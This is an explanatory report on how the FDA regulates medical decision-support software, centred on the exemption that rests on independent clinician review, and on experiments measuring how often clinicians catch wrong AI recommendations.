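# Independent clinician review as a regulatory boundary for autonomous medical AI

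## How the FDA decides which medical software to review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can be physical objects such as pacemakers, or software such as programs that look for tumours on scans or control insulin pumps. Makers of such software usually need the FDA's permission before they sell it. Congress has exempted some programs, including some clinical decision support (CDS), which is software that gives information or recommendations for decisions about a patient's care. To qualify, CDS must meet the independent-review criterion, under which the maker must intend the software to let a clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on them.

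Software that acts without a clinician cannot meet the requirement for independent clinician review, so its maker takes on a regulatory burden that a maker who keeps a clinician involved can sometimes avoid. This raises the questions of whether makers keep clinicians involved for that reason and whether doing so makes patients safer. The relevant products range from IDx-DR, which screens for an eye disease without a specialist's review, to language models that advise doctors.

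Software must meet four conditions to qualify for the exemption, and human review is only one of them. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its current guidance on the exemption, explains that another condition rules out software that analyses medical images. A program that measures a lung nodule on a CT scan is therefore a device even if a radiologist checks every measurement. Most of the AI products that the FDA has authorised are for radiology, so much of the field could never have avoided device regulation by having a doctor review the output. The doctor's role may still affect how hard it is to pass the FDA's review.

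### When software is a device

The legal definition of a medical device depends on the product's intended purpose. According to the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*, a device is an instrument, machine, implant or similar article intended to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. A product that works mainly through chemical action in the body may count as a drug instead. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from this definition. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists software for hospital administration, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping electronic patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. It also lists clinical decision support (CDS) software that meets the Act's four conditions, which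 is called non-device CDS.

The FDA applies its definition of a medical device to each software function separately. One hospital records system can contain a billing tool, a drug-allergy alert and a program that interprets heart tracings, and the heart program can be a device while the other two are not.

The federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses*, in the eCFR, bases a product's intended use on the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling. Evidence of that intent includes their advertising and statements, the product's design, and the circumstances in which they distribute it. A label saying that doctors must check every result is therefore some evidence of intended use, but it is not conclusive. A design that gives doctors no practical means of checking would be evidence that the product is intended for use without their review.

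Under the same regulation, a device authorised for one use does not gain a new intended use merely because the firm learns that clinicians are using it for another. By the same logic, if an authorised product is intended for use with a doctor checking its output, the maker's learning that doctors had stopped checking would not by itself change the intended use. Intended use concerns the review the maker planned for, so establishing how much review takes place in a clinic requires evidence from practice.

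### Risk classes and routes to market

Once a program counts as a device, its risk class largely determines what its maker has to do. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* describes three classes. Class I covers products with minimal potential for harm, such as elastic bandages. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including most AI software. Class III covers devices that sustain or support life, are implanted, or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

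General controls apply to all three classes, with some exemptions. They require makers to register their facilities, follow good manufacturing practice, label their products properly and report adverse events. For class II, the FDA can add special controls, usually written for one type of device. According to the FDA's *Regulatory Controls*, common ones include performance standards, special labelling, data that the maker must supply before sale, and surveillance afterwards. A recent set covers software that analyses images from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a tiny camera. According to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026*, the FDA published the order on November 30, 2026, and the controls address risks including algorithm failure and false positives. The classification dates from December 2023.

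Most devices that need permission get it by one of three routes. The fees below are the standard ones for the year starting October 2026, as listed in the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. Qualified small businesses pay about a quarter as much. The fees don't include the cost of the maker's own studies.

| Route | Devices | What the maker must show | Standard fee |
|---|---|---|---|
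| 510(k) clearance | Most of class II and some of class I | Substantial equivalence to a device already on the market | $28,653 |
| De Novo | New types of low or moderate risk | That general controls, with special controls if needed, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | $191,020 |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Valid scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness | $636,732 |

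In a 510(k), the maker compares the new device with a predicate, a similar device that has already been legally marketed. The two need not be identical. The comparison covers intended use, design, performance, safety and labelling, among other things. The FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices* allows a predicate that is no longer on sale. Only some 510(k) submissions require clinical evidence.

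A device of a new type has no predicate, so the law puts it in class III by default, however mild its risks. Through a De Novo request, the maker can ask the FDA to place it in class I or II instead. The National Institutes of Health guide *De Novo Pre Submission Meetings* (2023) describes the decision as a standalone determination, in which the FDA weighs the device's own probable benefits and risks instead of comparing it with an older product. The maker proposes a class, argues that particular controls would be adequate, and supplies test results, with clinical data where relevant. The FDA aims to decide within 150 days, not counting time on hold while the maker answers a formal request for more information, according to the agency's *De Novo Classification Request*. If the FDA declines the request, the device stays in class III and the maker may not sell it. If the FDA grants it, the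 agency publishes the new classification with any special controls, and the device can serve as a predicate. Later makers can then often use the 510(k) pathway without repeating the first maker's expensive work.

The FDA can find that a device is not substantially equivalent to an earlier one because it has a new intended use. If every earlier program of a given kind sent its results to a doctor for a decision, a version that works without the doctor may well have no usable predicate. De Novo is then the likely route, at least for the first such product.

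Premarket approval is the most demanding of the three. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes an application with sections for laboratory studies and clinical investigations. The clinical section includes study protocols, adverse reactions, device failures and data from each subject.

Nearly all FDA-authorised AI devices have come through the 510(k) route. *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, from the radiology trade publication AuntMinnie, reports a count by Pouyan Golshani and colleagues of 1,430 AI devices authorised from 1995 to 2025. Of these, 1,376 took the 510(k) route and 1,094 went through the FDA's radiology panel. In an earlier tally of 1,247 devices, FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found 36 De Novo decisions and 16 premarket approvals. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based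 Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the list had reached 1,614 devices by September 2026, none of them using generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. All these counts leave out software that never needed authorisation, so they cannot be used to estimate how many makers stayed outside FDA review by keeping a clinician in the product.

On April 1, 2026, the FDA refused an October 2025 petition to partially exempt four types of radiology device from 510(k) requirements. The petition covered software that detects or diagnoses findings on scans and software that alerts staff to urgent ones. The agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. It also did not accept a maker's past clearance as proof of competence. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes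 down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the decision letter, in which the agency wrote that a firm holding a clearance may have no experience with the processes used to develop the cleared device.

### Not a device, not enforced, or reviewed

Saying that the FDA "does not regulate" a program can mean two things. The program may fall outside the device definition, so the agency has no authority over it as a device. Or it may be a device whose requirements the FDA has chosen not to enforce because the risk is low, a policy called enforcement discretion. Both cases differ from that of a device the FDA has reviewed and allowed on to the market.

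Software that warns of dangerous drug combinations can fall into either of the unreviewed groups. It is non-device CDS if it is for doctors, draws on approved drug labelling or other peer-reviewed sources, and meets the independent-review criterion. If it is for patients, it is a device, because the exemption covers only software for health professionals. But the FDA lists interaction reports for patients among 19 kinds of software for which it does not enforce its requirements, so the patient version can also reach the market without review. By contrast, the FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online questionnaire for makers, gives an app that sends dosing commands to an insulin pump as an example of software on which the agency focuses its oversight.

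The FDA also applies enforcement discretion to apps that coach people with diabetes, body mass index calculators, and symptom checklists that suggest possible conditions. The January 2026 guidance extends the policy to some decision support software that gives a clinician a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. One of its examples is a program that drafts a summary and a proposed diagnosis from a radiologist's findings, for a clinician to revise and finalise. If the same program also analyses the image to produce those findings, the FDA treats it as a device under active oversight, even though the clinician's review is the same.

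Enforcement discretion also gives a maker less security than the exemption for non-device CDS. In *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019), the FDA commits only to not enforcing the requirements "at this time", and it could change that policy without Congress. The exemption is written into the statute, although the FDA can and does revise its interpretation of the statute's words.

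The FDA has not assessed the performance of software in either unreviewed group. The software may still work well, but hospitals and patients have to get evidence of that from another source. Registration with the FDA is not such evidence, because a maker can register its facility and list its product without having received clearance or approval.

### Assistive and autonomous software

FDA review of a product is separate from clinician review of its output. Assistive software sends its result to a clinician, who makes the decision. For example, a drug-interaction alert appears while a doctor is writing a prescription, and the doctor can heed it or dismiss it. Autonomous software produces a result that takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case first. A closed-loop artificial pancreas, for example, reads a patient's glucose level from a sensor and adjusts an insulin pump day and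 night, and no doctor reviews a dose before the patient receives it. The system is autonomous even if a doctor prescribed it and chose its settings, because the term refers to the individual decision.

An assistive design protects patients from the software's mistakes only if the clinician notices them. The main reason a clinician might not is automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's suggestions. The FDA divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, such as dropping a suitable drug because of a false warning, and errors of omission, such as prescribing a dangerous pair of drugs because no warning appeared. The agency says urgency makes the bias worse because the user has no time to weigh other information.

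The number of mistakes to notice depends on the software's accuracy, which researchers usually report as sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. Suppose a program screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill. If it flags 90 of the ill people and clears 810 of the 900 healthy people, its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, but half of the 180 people it flags are healthy. When the disease is rarer, a larger share of the program's flags are wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 people were ill, a program with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 9 of them and 99 healthy people, so only one flag in twelve would be correct.

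The errors a clinician can catch also depend on which results the clinician sees. In the first example, a doctor who examines only the 180 flagged patients can correct all 90 false alarms but will not see any of the 10 ill people the program missed. To find them, the doctor would have to examine the 820 patients the program cleared.

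## The 2016 exemption and the test of independent review

Section 3060(a) of the Cures Act, which became law on December 13, 2016, added the exemption for decision support to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act as section 520(o)(1)(E). According to the FDA's current guidance, a software function must meet all four criteria below, which the agency numbers 1 to 4 in this order.

| Criterion | What the maker must intend |
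|---|---|
| Images and signals | The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body |
| Medical information | The software displays, analyses or prints medical information, about a patient or in general (such as clinical studies and practice guidelines) |
| Recommendations | The software supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition |
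| Independent review | The software enables that professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, and the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when making a decision about an individual patient |

None of the four criteria for the exemption sets a minimum level of accuracy, so a mediocre program can qualify even when a more accurate one does not.

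### Which inputs and outputs qualify

The images-and-signals criterion and the medical-information criterion sort software by the data it uses. Signals include the electrical activity that sensors detect in the heart and the chemical reaction that a laboratory instrument turns into a potassium level. A pattern is a series of repeated measurements. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is therefore medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device.

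The FDA accepts that a continuum runs from a single measurement to a continuous stream, and its examples don't give an exact dividing line. Software that analyses a patient's hourly heart rate and blood oxygen fails the images-and-signals criterion. Software that uses daily readings to predict which heart failure patients will need hospital care is also a device, but the FDA's stated reasons concern its output and urgency, not its inputs. In January 2026 the agency added that routine vital signs from separate visits generally do not form a pattern. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), a comparison of the old and new guidance by two lawyers, treats this as more a clarification than a change.

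An image, signal or pattern can become medical information once a clinician or an authorised test has interpreted it. Software that analyses a mammogram is a device, but software that works from the radiologist's written report can qualify for the exemption. Similarly, a program that recommends drugs from a file of a patient's genetic variants is analysing a pattern, and so is not exempt. But if a doctor enters the mutation result from an FDA-authorised lung cancer test, a program that lists the approved drugs for that mutation can be exempt.

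Until 2026 the FDA interpreted medical information about a patient as information that clinicians normally discuss with one another or with patients. It now gives less weight to whether such discussion is common, provided that "well-understood and accepted sources", such as peer-reviewed literature and clinical guidelines, support the information's relevance to the patient's care. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not explained how it will treat tools built on new kinds of data or on emerging evidence.

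The FDA interprets the recommendations criterion as requiring software to give health care professionals advice that informs their judgement without replacing or directing it. These professionals include doctors, nurses, pharmacists, social workers and technologists. A list of treatment options meets the criterion, even if the software ranks them, but a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction does not. The FDA now declines to enforce its requirements for some software that produces such diagnoses or instructions.

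### When software that meets the criteria is still a device

Congress also let the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the FDA, bring exempt software back under device rules. According to a footnote in the FDA's guidance, the Secretary can issue a final order finding that a software function would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The Secretary must first give notice and allow a period for comment. A final order ends the function's exemption, even if clinicians can review everything it recommends.

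The exemption never covers software that meets the legal criteria for class III, or software used in making and transfusing blood to help prevent disease, no matter what the software lets a clinician see. *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions* (2017), which the law firm Akin Gump issued three weeks after the Act became law, concluded that many decision support functions were still open to FDA regulation.

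An order of this kind requires a finding about harm and a chance for the public to comment. The FDA can publish guidance on what the four criteria mean without either, and this difference later became one of the industry's main complaints.

### What the clinician must be able to see

To meet the independent-review criterion, a maker has to give clinicians enough information to judge the software's advice. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling cover four subjects:

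- The purpose of the product, including the professionals who will use it and the patients it is for.
- The medical information that the software needs as input, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have.
- A plain-language account of how the maker developed and validated the algorithm. It should summarise the general approach, such as an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning. It should also describe the data, so that clinicians can tell whether they represent their own patients, and report the results of validation studies, including any groups in which the algorithm is untested or unreliable.
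- Relevant information about the individual patient, including what the software does not know because a value is missing, corrupted or unexpected.

Missing values matter because a doctor may not be able to tell from a recommendation that the patient's record is incomplete. Suppose a program suggests a drug that can harm people with weak kidneys, and the record contains no recent kidney test. A doctor who sees a notice about the missing result can order the test. Without the notice, the doctor may assume that the program has taken the patient's kidneys into account.

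The descriptions of the software's purpose, inputs and algorithm are the same for every patient, so a clinician might read them only once. They help the clinician decide how far to trust the product in general. To check one recommendation, the clinician needs the information about that patient. The FDA adds that it helps to see how the software applied its logic to the case, for instance by matching the patient's details to the criteria in a practice guideline.

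These are recommendations, and a maker can take another approach if it still enables independent review. But the FDA expects makers to explain the basis of the advice, with adequate background in plain language, even when the software is complex or proprietary.

Since January 2026 the agency has also asked makers to avoid "information overload" by putting the details most relevant to the decision first. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the disclosures in the earlier guidance were nearly impossible to provide, and they expect companies with complex or secret algorithms to welcome the change. A busy doctor is more likely to read a short explanation, but it contains fewer of the details that might expose an error.

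The FDA's guidance contains almost nothing about AI beyond listing it as one possible approach. At a town hall for industry on March 11, 2026, the FDA official Aneesh Deoras answered a question about large language models, a kind of generative AI. According to the transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), Deoras said such software may meet the independent-review criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations.

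### Two lists, one exempt

Two of the FDA's examples show how much can depend on disclosure. Both programs use information from a patient's medical record to give a professional a list of options. One suggests treatments for end-stage kidney disease, and the other suggests what to do after an annual mammogram.

| | Kidney-disease program | Mammography program |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the list | Practice guidelines | An algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites |
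| Purpose, users and patients | Clearly identified | Clearly identified |
| Urgency | Not time-critical | Not time-critical |
| Inputs | Clearly identified, with requirements for data quality | Not adequately disclosed |
| Development and validation | A plain-language description, plus guidelines that describe the studies behind them | A summary of performance, without details such as whether the development and validation data were independent, or the mix of sites, breast density and ethnicity |
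| The individual patient | How the patient's details match the guideline criteria, and whether any expected input is missing | Nothing about the main variables that influenced the recommendation |
| Status | Non-device CDS | Device |

The FDA assumes in both cases that the professional has enough time and training to assess the evidence, and it doesn't suggest that the mammography program is less accurate. A doctor could disagree with either list after examining the patient, but with the mammography program, the doctor could not tell which parts of the record the algorithm had considered, or whether it had worked well in women with similarly dense breasts.

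These two programs differ in how they work as well as in what they disclose. Another pair of FDA examples comes closer to isolating disclosure. Both programs in that pair rank approved treatments by searching a database of clinical studies, using the patient's diagnosis and demographic details. The one for cancer drugs passes the test of independent review because it gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the warnings from the drugs' labels. The one for depression treatments is a device because it gives the doctor none of these things.

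The maker of the depression program could apparently qualify by adding the missing material, without changing how the program ranks anything. The maker of the mammography program could easily publish the program's inputs and describe its data, but it would also need to identify the variables that drove each recommendation, which can be hard with a complex trained model.

Software can pass the independent review test without following a published guideline. In another FDA example, a program compares the daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease against those of similar people in a database, then lists follow-up options such as a scan or an office visit. It flags missing days of step data and widely varying counts for the professional. The FDA treats the program as non-device CDS if it meets the other criteria.

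### Why urgent decisions fail

Disclosure does not help a clinician who has no time to read it, so the FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the independent-review criterion. The agency also holds that urgency worsens automation bias, but its guidance supports this with only a 2004 aeronautics conference paper by M.L. Cummings. Experiments with clinicians provide more direct evidence on whether it does.

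One of the FDA's examples is a program that uses a radiologist's reported findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre. A specialist has already interpreted the scan, so the software's inputs don't rule out the exemption. The program is still a device because it gives a specific output and the transfer decision is urgent. Alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are devices for the same reasons.

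The FDA has not said how little time makes a decision time-critical, and Covington lists this among the questions that the 2026 guidance leaves open. Deoras partly answered it at the town hall, saying that use in acute or intensive care does not automatically make software a device, and that an alert can be exempt if the professional has enough time to consider the basis for it. The test is therefore how quickly the professional must decide, not how ill the patient is.

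The heart failure example is hard to reconcile with this principle. The FDA classes software that predicts hospital admission from daily measurements as supporting a time-critical decision, but it doesn't say how far ahead the software predicts. If the warning came a week before the likely admission, a doctor would seem to have plenty of time to review it.

### The 2022 reading and its critics

The FDA's first final guidance on the exemption, issued on September 28, 2022, was stricter. In it, the FDA (2022) said that software for urgent decisions and software that gave a single, specific answer both failed the recommendations criterion, because they directed a professional's judgement instead of supporting it. The agency argued that users are more likely to accept an answer without weighing other information when they see only one than when they see several options.

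The FDA also classed a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output. A program that calculated a patient's chance of developing the disease was therefore a device, however fully it explained the calculation.

Lawyers and software companies objected that none of this was in the statute. Cooley's *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023) noted that the new interpretation included parameters that the statute does not specifically set out. According to Covington, the FDA appeared to rely heavily on Congress's use of the plural "recommendations", a reading that many people thought went beyond what Congress intended. The requirement for several options was also awkward in practice, since a software maker had to offer a list even when only one choice was medically appropriate.

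On February 6, 2023, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance. Fox's *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance* lists software developers, patient groups, clinical societies, healthcare providers and insurers among the coalition's members. The coalition wanted the FDA to state that exempt software can recommend a single diagnosis or treatment and, as MedTech Dive reported, that urgency does not automatically make software a device.

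In the petition, the coalition also accused the FDA of an "end run" around the process that Congress had set up for extending the agency's oversight. The coalition argued that the FDA should have used that process if it believed some exempt software was dangerous, and added that the agency's own record on such software showed no public health problem. *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that Bradley Merrill Thompson, the coalition's lawyer, said the petition would also give companies legal cover if they followed their own reading of the law.

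The "end run" argument is weaker than it first looks, because an order is necessary only for software that meets all four criteria, and the FDA's position was that urgent and single-answer software had never met them. The dispute is therefore about what the criteria mean. The FDA had a good case for excluding urgent software, but it relied on the wrong criterion. It is hard to read anything about time into the phrase "supporting or providing recommendations", but urgent software plainly fails the independent review criterion, since a doctor with no time cannot review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA's case for excluding single-answer software was weaker, because software that offers only one option can still be offering it as a suggestion.

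The EHR Association, which represents makers of electronic health records, had a different concern. It told the FDA that hospitals often create and configure their own alerts, so it was unclear who would have to comply. In July 2023, *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal* (McCarty, 2023) reported that Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, had filed the second petition to withdraw the guidance. Others found the guidance's clarity helpful, including Bayesian Health, which makes software that detects sepsis, and the Mayo Clinic, which was developing algorithms for heart conditions, according to MedTech Dive.

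In April 2024 Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor and the ranking member of the Senate's health committee, wrote to the FDA's commissioner to complain that the agency had widened its authority without showing that the tools were likely to cause serious harm (Senate HELP Committee, 2024). He asked what evidence the FDA had reviewed on automation bias and whether it had any reports of harm to patients. The agency did not change its position at first. *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance*, by the insurer Medmarc, describes a list of answers the FDA posted on December 20, 2024, under which exempt software still had to offer options rather than a single recommendation.

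### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced the 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, without first asking for public comment. Commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

The FDA did not accept the argument that a single recommendation meets the recommendations criterion, but it extended enforcement discretion to cases where only one option is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a program that recommends a specific approved antibiotic and one that sorts patients with chronic back pain into conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon. Gonzalez and Newberger found it unclear why the FDA had not simply read the criterion more broadly.

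Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how a maker should decide that only one option is clinically appropriate. This gap is important because a maker whose program presents one antibiotic has already judged that the alternatives are not worth showing, and the clinician is supposed to review that judgement too. The FDA has also dropped its 2022 argument that a single answer makes automation bias more likely.

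The agency moved urgency from the recommendations criterion to the independent-review criterion. Covington concluded that this made little practical difference, since urgent software is a device either way, and so did Gonzalez and Newberger. But the move fits the new enforcement policy, which excuses software only for failing the recommendations criterion. Urgent software now also fails the independent-review criterion, so the policy does not excuse it.

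On January 29 the FDA reissued the guidance with a minor correction that did not change the policy. The agency deleted leftover references to time-critical decisions on two pages so that the text matched the January 6 version.

One of the new examples shows how a small change to a program can alter its status. The program predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, for a professional to consider. It uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and blood level of BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The program fails the recommendations criterion because it gives a single output, but the FDA does not enforce the agency's requirements for it. The agency also considers two variants, and Deoras explained at the town hall which criteria they fail.

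| Version of the risk score | Other criteria it fails | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of future events, from the inputs above | None | Enforcement discretion |
| The same inputs, but risk within the next 24 hours | Independent review | Active oversight as a device |
| The same score, with added data on genetic variants that have no established relevance | Images and signals, and medical information | Active oversight as a device |

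The 24-hour version uses the same familiar inputs as the original, and its maker could explain the calculation just as well, but it fails because the FDA thinks the professional would have to act before reviewing the explanation. However, Deoras said that software predicting harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail, and Gonzalez and Newberger could not tell which time horizons would be long enough. Another FDA example suggests that estimates of death or complications 90 days after a lung transplant are acceptable, while predictions of death during surgery based on near real-time measurements are not.

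The genetic version is a device because the variant data are a pattern and accepted sources do not support their relevance. It would still be a device even if a doctor spent an hour on the score and read a full account of how the program produced it.

### Enabling review without requiring it

The main weakness of the independent-review criterion is that it depends on a program's intended use, not on how clinicians actually use it. Suppose a hospital installs the kidney-disease program, and its doctors choose the first option every time without opening the guidelines. The program is still exempt, just as it would be if they checked every recommendation carefully, because its maker gave them the information they needed and did not intend them to rely primarily on the list. A patient therefore cannot tell from the exemption whether anyone is catching the program's errors.

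The FDA may not have checked the maker's disclosures either, because makers don't have to ask the agency whether their software is a device. Deoras encouraged companies to ask if they had questions.

Judging the product instead of its users is defensible. A regulator can inspect a program's design and labelling before anyone relies on it, but cannot observe every consultation. Doctors' habits also differ. If a program's status depended on those habits, the same software might be exempt in one hospital and classed as a device in another, and its maker could not know in advance which rules to follow.

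The Clinical Decision Support Coalition makes a related argument, reported by Al-Faruque, that if software is transparent enough for users to reach their own conclusions, any error they make is a matter for the state boards that oversee medical practice. This is a fair way to divide legal authority, but it doesn't make errors easier to notice. A board that investigates one doctor's mistake is poorly placed to discover that a program is misleading hundreds of doctors in the same way.

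A regulator could get better evidence without watching every consultation. For example, a maker could give its program to a sample of clinicians, include some wrong recommendations, and count how many the clinicians reject. The FDA's guidance allows for something similar, noting that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the independent-review criterion. At the town hall, Deoras said that the FDA may ask for information on this testing if it doubts that a product qualifies. But the agency has no specific recommendations on what test would be enough, so a maker has no official figure for how many wrong recommendations clinicians should catch.

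## Experiments on whether clinicians catch software errors

Medical researchers have measured how many software errors clinicians catch, usually by giving them cases where some of the software's advice is wrong and counting how often they follow the wrong advice. Some of these experiments use software that reads images, which counts as a device no matter how well a clinician can review it. These experiments still test the exemption's assumption that a professional who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong.

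The experiments give limited support to the assumption that clinicians will catch software errors. Clinicians reject some wrong advice but follow much of it, and explanations and sources have not reliably helped them tell right advice from wrong. Clinicians are usually more accurate with software than without it. But when the software is more accurate than the clinicians, those who can overrule it tend to do worse than the software would by itself.

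### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the largest effects. In the experiment, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories that guide a patient's next steps. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

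| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists always had the scan, so they could have checked each suggestion against it. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong.

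Doctors who get advice from a language model usually judge a written argument instead of an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary references. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

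Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. That difference is averaged over six cases, only three of which had flawed advice. If the whole loss fell on those three, it averaged about 28 points per case. Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants did so. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

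Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested physicians on a model's own mistakes, whereas both experiments above used planted errors. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks, answers a dermatology question and shows the passages it relied on. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could change their own answers. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these cases (65%).

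That is much better than the mammogram readers did, perhaps because these physicians had committed to an answer before seeing the advice. But it leaves out the cases in which the physician was wrong to begin with. The published counts imply another 44 decisions in which CORA and the physician were both wrong, and the physicians didn't correct any of them. Overall, physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases in which CORA was wrong, or about a third.

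Shared errors matter because a reviewer is unlikely to catch a mistake they would have made themselves. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons, and proposes a way for health systems to audit this overlap. Overlap seems most likely in hard cases. In the experiment reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians working without AI chose the best treatment only 47.1% of the time.

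The most reassuring figure comes from a trial with difficult kidney cases. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, found that only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became incorrect after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. The 69 are probably all the initially correct answers, including those where GPT-5 was also right, because they make up about a quarter of the group's answers and the group's accuracy before it saw any advice was 25.4%. If so, fewer doctors resisted wrong advice than the figure suggests, though one reversal is still very few.

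Experience seems to help more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, some of which carried false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans with false findings as unremarkable when they read without AI, but only 23.3% when they read with it. The very experienced readers' ratings did not change. Each group had so few readers that the contrast with the mammogram experiment could be due to the individuals involved.

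### Whether explanations and sources help

The independent-review criterion depends on clinicians making good use of the information they get. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested one kind of explanation with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each patient's breathing failure. Some of the predictions they saw came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one such model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

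Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the prediction was based on. If the model was biased, the heatmap could highlight something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density, and a clinician who understood the heatmap had good reason to reject the prediction.

| Change from the clinicians' baseline accuracy of 73.0% | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
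|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit remains possible. Jabbour attributed the problem to clinicians having to understand both the explanation and what it shows about the model.

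A heatmap is a crude explanation, but a language model can produce a written one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. Neither the bare diagnosis nor the list produced a significant gain.

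Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed it 30% of the time, about the same as those who saw a bare answer (25% to 31%). The advantage over the bare answer seems to have arisen because the model was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, and because radiologists accepted its correct answers more readily.

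Radiologists who saw the list did worst, following the model's first choice between 63% and 80% of the time when it was wrong. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA preferred lists to single answers because it thought a single answer encouraged automation bias, but this experiment suggests the opposite. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of alternatives. However, the model erred on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so a different set of cases could change these rates a lot.

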